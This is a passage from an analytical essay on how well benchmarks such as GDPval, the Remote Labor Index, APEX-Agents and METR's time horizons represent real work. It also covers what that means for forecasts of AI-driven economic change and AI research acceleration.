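Most of the gap between GDPval and the written tasks comes from their different standards of success. By the estimate above, about 82% of GPT-5's work on GDPval was usable. The median public GDPval task takes five hours, and at that length Mertens and colleagues' curve gives the leading models of summer 2025 a success rate of 68%. These figures are much closer than 39% and 70%, and GDPval's is now higher.

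A stricter standard can't explain the low scores on the Remote Labor Index, though. Requiring the written tasks to be done better than an average worker would do them, rather than just usably, roughly halved the success rate, but GPT-5's rate on the Index's freelance projects was 23 times lower than its win rate on GDPval.

The gap is probably due mainly to the kind of product each study calls for. Most of the freelance projects call for video, 3D models, drawings, sound or other products that a language model can't simply write. GDPval mostly calls for documents, spreadsheets and slides, and the third study for plain text. The choice of projects widened the gap by excluding two kinds of work that suit language models. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing because they judged that AI could already do much of it, and back-end programming because evaluators couldn't easily check it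 in a web browser. The few early successes were mostly in audio, images, report writing and code for interactive charts.

Tasks that require files can go wrong in ways that written answers can't. More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 made for GDPval contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues eliminated the squares with new instructions, which included telling the model to convert its documents to images and inspect them before submitting. The instructions also raised the model's win rate by five percentage points. Such failures are weak evidence of whether a model understands accounting or law, but they still leave the client without usable work.

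The chance to revise matters for the same reason. A client who received only eight seconds of an eight-minute video would ask for the rest, and a freelancer would supply it. None of the three studies lets a model respond to a client's complaint. The critic in the new Remote Labor Index setup is a partial substitute, though it can only predict what the client would object to. One-attempt scores therefore understate what a person could get from these models with a few rounds of comments, probably most where a single technical fault spoils the product.

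All three studies supply a nearly complete brief, which helps explain how their tasks differ from ordinary jobs more than why the studies disagree. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 performed worse and had difficulty working out the context.

APEX-Agents, a benchmark from the company Mercor, has 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law that come with folders full of irrelevant files, duplicates and half-finished projects. The tasks take experts about two hours on average, and the best score in February 2026 was 30%, for Claude Opus 4.6. That model has a 12-hour time horizon, so on METR's curve it should complete about 83% of two-hour tasks. The clutter may explain part of the gap, but Brand and Burnham report that the task writers also used language models to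 make the tasks harder, which would lower the score even without the clutter.

APEX-Agents uses an AI judge that checks answers against a list of facts, which may be adequate for that kind of answer but would not be for the freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for those projects and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older AI models. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human evaluators accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive AI-generated picture of a redesigned bathroom alongside a crude 3D model that looked nothing like it. A judge has to open the 3D model to notice the mismatch. The automated judge did rank the AI models in nearly the right order, so it could still be useful for tracking progress.

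### The work that none of them samples

These studies cover more than software, unlike METR's, but they keep most of its other filters. Each task is digital work that starts with a single request and ends with a single product, which someone can judge immediately. The request includes everything needed except what a model can find on the web, and nobody has to consult a colleague, protect a client's confidential records or deal with the consequences a year later. These conditions are fairly realistic for freelancers, who often know little about a client's business, but much less realistic for employees. No model met the employee standard on Epoch AI's own tasks.

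The occupations in a sample can also make it look broader than it is. Mertens and colleagues have 6,510 ratings for management tasks and 5,235 for doctors, nurses and other health practitioners, with success rates of 56% and 65% respectively. Those rates cover only the parts of the work that can be done in writing. Installation, maintenance and repair has the highest rate of any group, 69%, even though the study included no physical repairs.

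The researchers tried to limit this problem by having GPT-5 check that each example represented a meaningful part of the original task. In their instructions, they illustrated the difficulty with a home health aide who helps people bathe, eat and dress. Writing a procedure for helping someone eat covers at most 10% of that task.

Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, though mostly in limited settings, and that they are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3% of job tasks. Even in highly controlled environments, robots can do little of the work of nurses or general repair workers. About a fifth of all working time goes to tasks that neither robots nor language models can yet do, because the tasks require physical skills that robots lack or consist largely of dealing with people.

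The samples of management work also leave out dealing with people. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that need a team or conversations with the client, and GDPval excludes tasks that depend on communication between people. In one of the third study's written tasks, a hotel manager has to produce a weekend schedule after two housekeepers call in sick for Saturday. A model can produce a schedule that satisfies every rule about hours and rest, but the manager still has to persuade someone to come in.

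## What follows for forecasts if the suites are not representative?

Forecasters use METR's chart to estimate when AI will transform the economy, although none of the suites tests work such as persuading a housekeeper to come in on a Saturday. These forecasts need not assume that all work resembles programming. Some forecasters expect AI's progress in other work to follow its progress in software after a delay. Others think a suite needs to represent only AI research, because automating that would speed up everything else. Others think scores on many benchmarks reflect one general ability. Skeptics reply that the tasks AI does worst will limit how quickly it can change jobs and economies.

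### Where is the ten-minute AGI?

Ho argues that if the best AI of May 2025 could do most tasks that take people an hour, it should have taken over a large share of short tasks. It hadn't, so the world didn't have even a "ten-minute AGI", an artificial general intelligence that can do most things people do in ten minutes. Ho concludes that horizons measured on software tasks can't apply to ordinary work.

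Ho argues that horizons differ between domains, that real tasks depend on context a model lacks, and that many uses need far more than 50% reliability. His rule of thumb is that the horizon is inversely proportional to the required odds of success. A 99% success rate means odds of 99 to one, so a one-hour horizon at 50% reliability shrinks to about 36 seconds. Ho admits that this extrapolates the curve well beyond the range where the data are good.

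The argument is weakest where it infers that AI can't do a task because the task hasn't been automated, since people may simply be slow to adopt AI. Ho responds with a survey of workers who had never deliberately used AI at work. Of these, 58% said that AI tools were not helpful, required or used in their jobs, and only 14% said they didn't understand how to use them. But the first answer covers both jobs where AI can't do the work and jobs where the employer hasn't introduced it, so the survey doesn't rule out slow adoption.

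Ho doesn't reject METR's trend. He puts more weight on the doubling time than on the current horizon, and the simplest argument for using the chart also relies more on the doubling time.

### A gap in level as a delay

If horizons double equally fast everywhere, a field with a short horizon is only late. Thomas Kwa predicted something close to this in a discussion of Ho's essay. He expected benchmarks that track economic output more closely to be harder by a constant factor but to improve at similar rates. If he is right, and the trend lasts long enough for the other field to catch up, then

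delay = doubling time × log₂(gap)

A 50-fold gap, which is within the range METR found for computer use, is 5.6 doublings. That means a delay of 20 months at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, or 40 months at the original seven. An error in the size of the gap changes the delay little, because a 100-fold gap adds only one more doubling.

The same calculation can include reliability, with the two gaps multiplied together and their delays added. If a field has a horizon 50 times shorter than software's and also needs 99% success, which by Ho's rule adds another factor of 100, the total gap is 5,000-fold. Closing it would take 12.3 doublings, which is 44 months at the faster rate and about seven years at the slower one.

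A mistake about the growth rate is much more serious, as METR's 20-month doubling time for driving suggests. The table uses GPT-6 Astra's reported software horizon of 40 hours and a hypothetical field whose horizon is 50 times shorter, or 48 minutes.

| Doubling time in the lagging field | Time to reach 40 hours | Time to reach one working month (167 hours) | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
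| 3.6 months | 20 months | 28 months | About 100,000-fold |
| 7 months | 40 months | 54 months | 380-fold |
| 20 months | 113 months | 154 months | 8-fold |

When fields improve at different rates, the delay between them depends on the target task length. If the software time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach a working month in about seven months. The field in the bottom row is therefore more than nine years behind at 40 hours and about 12 years behind at a working month. Each further doubling of the target length adds 16 months to the delay.

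The argument therefore depends on equal growth, which nobody has measured in most occupations. Computer use kept pace with software, but AI companies train heavily for both. Another participant in the discussion of Ho's essay expected benchmarks closer to economic output to improve more slowly. Kwa himself had guessed in April 2025 that horizons on well-defined tasks would double every three to four months, while ability on more realistic tasks would keep doubling every seven months. At those rates, a 50-fold gap would widen to about 160-fold in a year. Naam believes the gap is already widening, although OpenAI's success rates on delegated tasks of a few hours have risen about as fast as METR's trend predicts.

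The formula could also be too pessimistic for fields with horizons of a few minutes, if difficulty in those fields has a flat stretch like the one Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's tasks.

### Does a suite only need to represent AI research?

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote *AI 2027*, relies on a different argument. It holds that software suites measure progress toward automating AI research, and that AI will improve much faster once it can do that research. The better AI will then learn the work that the suites omit, such as nursing, so the omission matters little. METR takes the predicted acceleration seriously. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, the announcement of a METR pilot study, cites economic models in which automation compresses many years of progress into months.

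The first step is difficult, even for coding. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, called METR's coding trend the "best individual piece of evidence" for forecasting coding automation. To get a date from it, they had to decide how long a horizon an AI needs before a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At the four-month doubling time he was using, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

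By August the group had become more critical of the method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it has "huge weaknesses". It is unclear which horizon corresponds to their milestone, or whether any finite one does, and people disagree about how much the growth of horizons will speed up. According to METR's January note on the limits of horizons, different assumptions about this speed-up can move the group's date for automated coding from 2028 to 2050.

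Even with perfect coding, researchers would still have to decide which experiments are worth running, and experiments take time and computing power that better code can't eliminate. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America. Ho thinks forecasters disagree in good part because they differ on how much a shortage of computing power for experiments will hold research back.

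Proponents answer that judgment is improving too. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, linearly extrapolate the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at directing research. They get a date of July or September 2027 for an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The extrapolation doesn't account for any further speedup from automation. It also depends on research taste being measurable on a scale that can be extrapolated, and there are too few direct tests of judgment to confirm that.

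Lifland and colleagues' better answer is that AI research is already speeding up, despite slow experiments and imperfect judgment. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. Lifland and colleagues convert METR's estimates into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI, which is roughly what remains after removing the 20% of the extra pace attributed to other causes. Under even their most aggressive model, the chance of so large a speedup by November had been less than 4%. The METR report influenced their new forecasts more than any other single source.

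A 1.7-fold speedup in overall progress is much stronger evidence than a 1.7-fold speedup in coding, because the overall figure already includes delays from slow experiments and human decisions, which a coding measurement leaves out.

But some of the evidence for this speedup also comes from benchmarks. METR's main public estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and concerns well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026) writes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how far the findings apply to more complex work. He reports that the estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. The drop to 1.4 may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other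 companies' models.

METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding bears on the objection about experiments, but outsiders can't check it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the finding but regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remain very uncertain about it.

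The last step, from better AI research to every other kind of work, has the least evidence. Lifland and colleagues all think the automated researcher will probably arrive in 2027, but they give only a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. White-collar work also excludes most of what nurses, drivers and builders do. A much better AI might design better robots and training methods for those jobs, but someone would still have to build the robots and test them among people.

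### Waiting for the slowest task

Skeptics point out that most products need several kinds of work, and that being very good at one kind doesn't make up for being unable to do another. As AI speeds up some parts of a job, the other parts take up more of the time that remains. If AI makes a share f of the work s times faster, then

speedup of the whole job = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

Making half of a job ten times faster makes the whole job 1.8 times faster. Even if that half took no time, the whole job would only be twice as fast.

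This is a problem for any average horizon. In its January note, METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, at a time when the best software horizon was nearly five hours. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 24 minutes. That average would be no use to someone who wanted AI to run a café, because the café couldn't open until the AI could make coffee.

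The slowest part need not be something AI does badly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative but expect its effects to be limited more by how fast people and organizations change than by its capabilities. They reject the view that superintelligence will remove these obstacles. Two of them had compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025.

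In *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, Neely (2026) relays the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. If, for example, discovery took four years and trials took eight, instant discovery would cut the total by a third. Trials take years partly because doctors have to wait to see how patients fare, and an AI with a longer horizon would have to wait too. So even a forecast based on a suite that represented all medical work perfectly could be badly wrong about when new medicines will arrive.

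People can reorganize the work, and AI could change how they work as electricity and the internet did. Kapoor and colleagues largely agree, since they want serious reform of institutions, and Neely thinks the useful question is whether someone can redesign the trials. They therefore disagree with forecasters such as the AI Futures Project mostly about speed. Redesigning a trial requires willing regulators and doctors, and the horizon data has no bearing on how long they will need.

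Partial automation also has value long before AI can do a whole job. In METR's experiment on a fixed research task, Claude Fable 5 saved people a good deal of time, though no one handed it the whole task. METR (2026) applied the same point to AI research in a May review of an Anthropic risk report. One of its criticisms was that Anthropic's argument left out how much AI research might accelerate before full automation.

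A time horizon is a poor guide to how much partial automation is worth. METR explained in a January note that doubling a horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. An agent may need help half as often but fail in more complicated ways. If it needs five 12-minute interventions instead of ten six-minute ones, its supervisor still spends an hour. To calculate the speedup, researchers would have to record how long people spend prompting the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and doing the rest of the work themselves.

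The right measure depends on the forecast. To predict when AI could replace accountants entirely, a forecaster needs AI's time horizon on the part of accounting it does worst. AI's weakest task matters less for predicting how much faster accountants will work, which requires records of how they spend their time when using AI.

### One ability behind many scores

A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others, which is why Epoch AI can usefully combine many benchmarks into one index. If a single general ability produces most of these scores, software tasks should be as good an indicator of it as any others, and the same ability should also help with work that nobody has tested.

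The timing of recent progress supports the first part of this argument. *METR Time Horizons* considers whether the faster growth since 2024 could be an artifact of METR's coding tasks, and compares it with Epoch AI's index, where progress also became about twice as fast in early 2024. Nguyen and Fithian estimated ability scores without human completion times, and their scores closely matched METR's horizons. So METR's chart probably measures something that many benchmarks share.

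Benchmarks that rise together are evidence that progress is broad, but even perfectly correlated benchmarks can grow at very different rates. If one time horizon doubles every four months and another every 20 months, both are straight lines on a logarithmic chart, so their logarithms correlate perfectly across successive models.

The most serious objection is that the benchmarks all filter tasks in the same way. Even Epoch AI's evidence of acceleration comes mostly from programming and mathematics. Naam notes more generally that mechanically scored tests select "cut and dry" tasks over messy real work. If every benchmark in an index selects tasks this way, we can't learn from their agreement how models do on the work left out. Epoch AI's hand-graded tests on its own work, for example, found a wide gap between two models that score nearly the same on the index.

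The index also has a problem with its scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has nothing like the Celsius scale, on which each degree adds the same amount of heat. Benchmark scores and similar measures are related to capability but not identical to it. Whether progress became "twice as fast" therefore depends on the measure, and stretching one part of the scale could make the acceleration disappear.

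Revenue is a check that doesn't depend on automatic scoring, because customers pay for AI that helps with their own messy work. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of eightfold a year in 2026. These rates imply doubling times of about 7, 5.4 and 4 months, close to METR's doubling times for software.

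The match between time-horizon growth and revenue growth gives some support to the general-ability argument, but it may mislead. Revenue can grow because more people discover an existing ability. Todd also attributes much of the acceleration in revenue to Anthropic's rising share of the total, as its own revenue was growing about tenfold a year. Some of the revenue comes from programming itself. By April, Anthropic's coding agent alone was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues. *METR Time Horizons* calls it "a bit suspicious" that horizons, effective computing power and revenue all grow about tenfold a year, but leans toward coincidence.

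*METR Time Horizons* concludes that at least one of three things must be true: models can master METR's and Epoch AI's benchmarks without becoming AGI, the rapid pace of progress is temporary, or AGI will arrive in the late 2020s. The author's best guess was that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues still found time horizons doubling every 3.6 months. The longer progress continues without slowing, the more a forecast depends on whether models can master the benchmarks and still be unable to do most other work.
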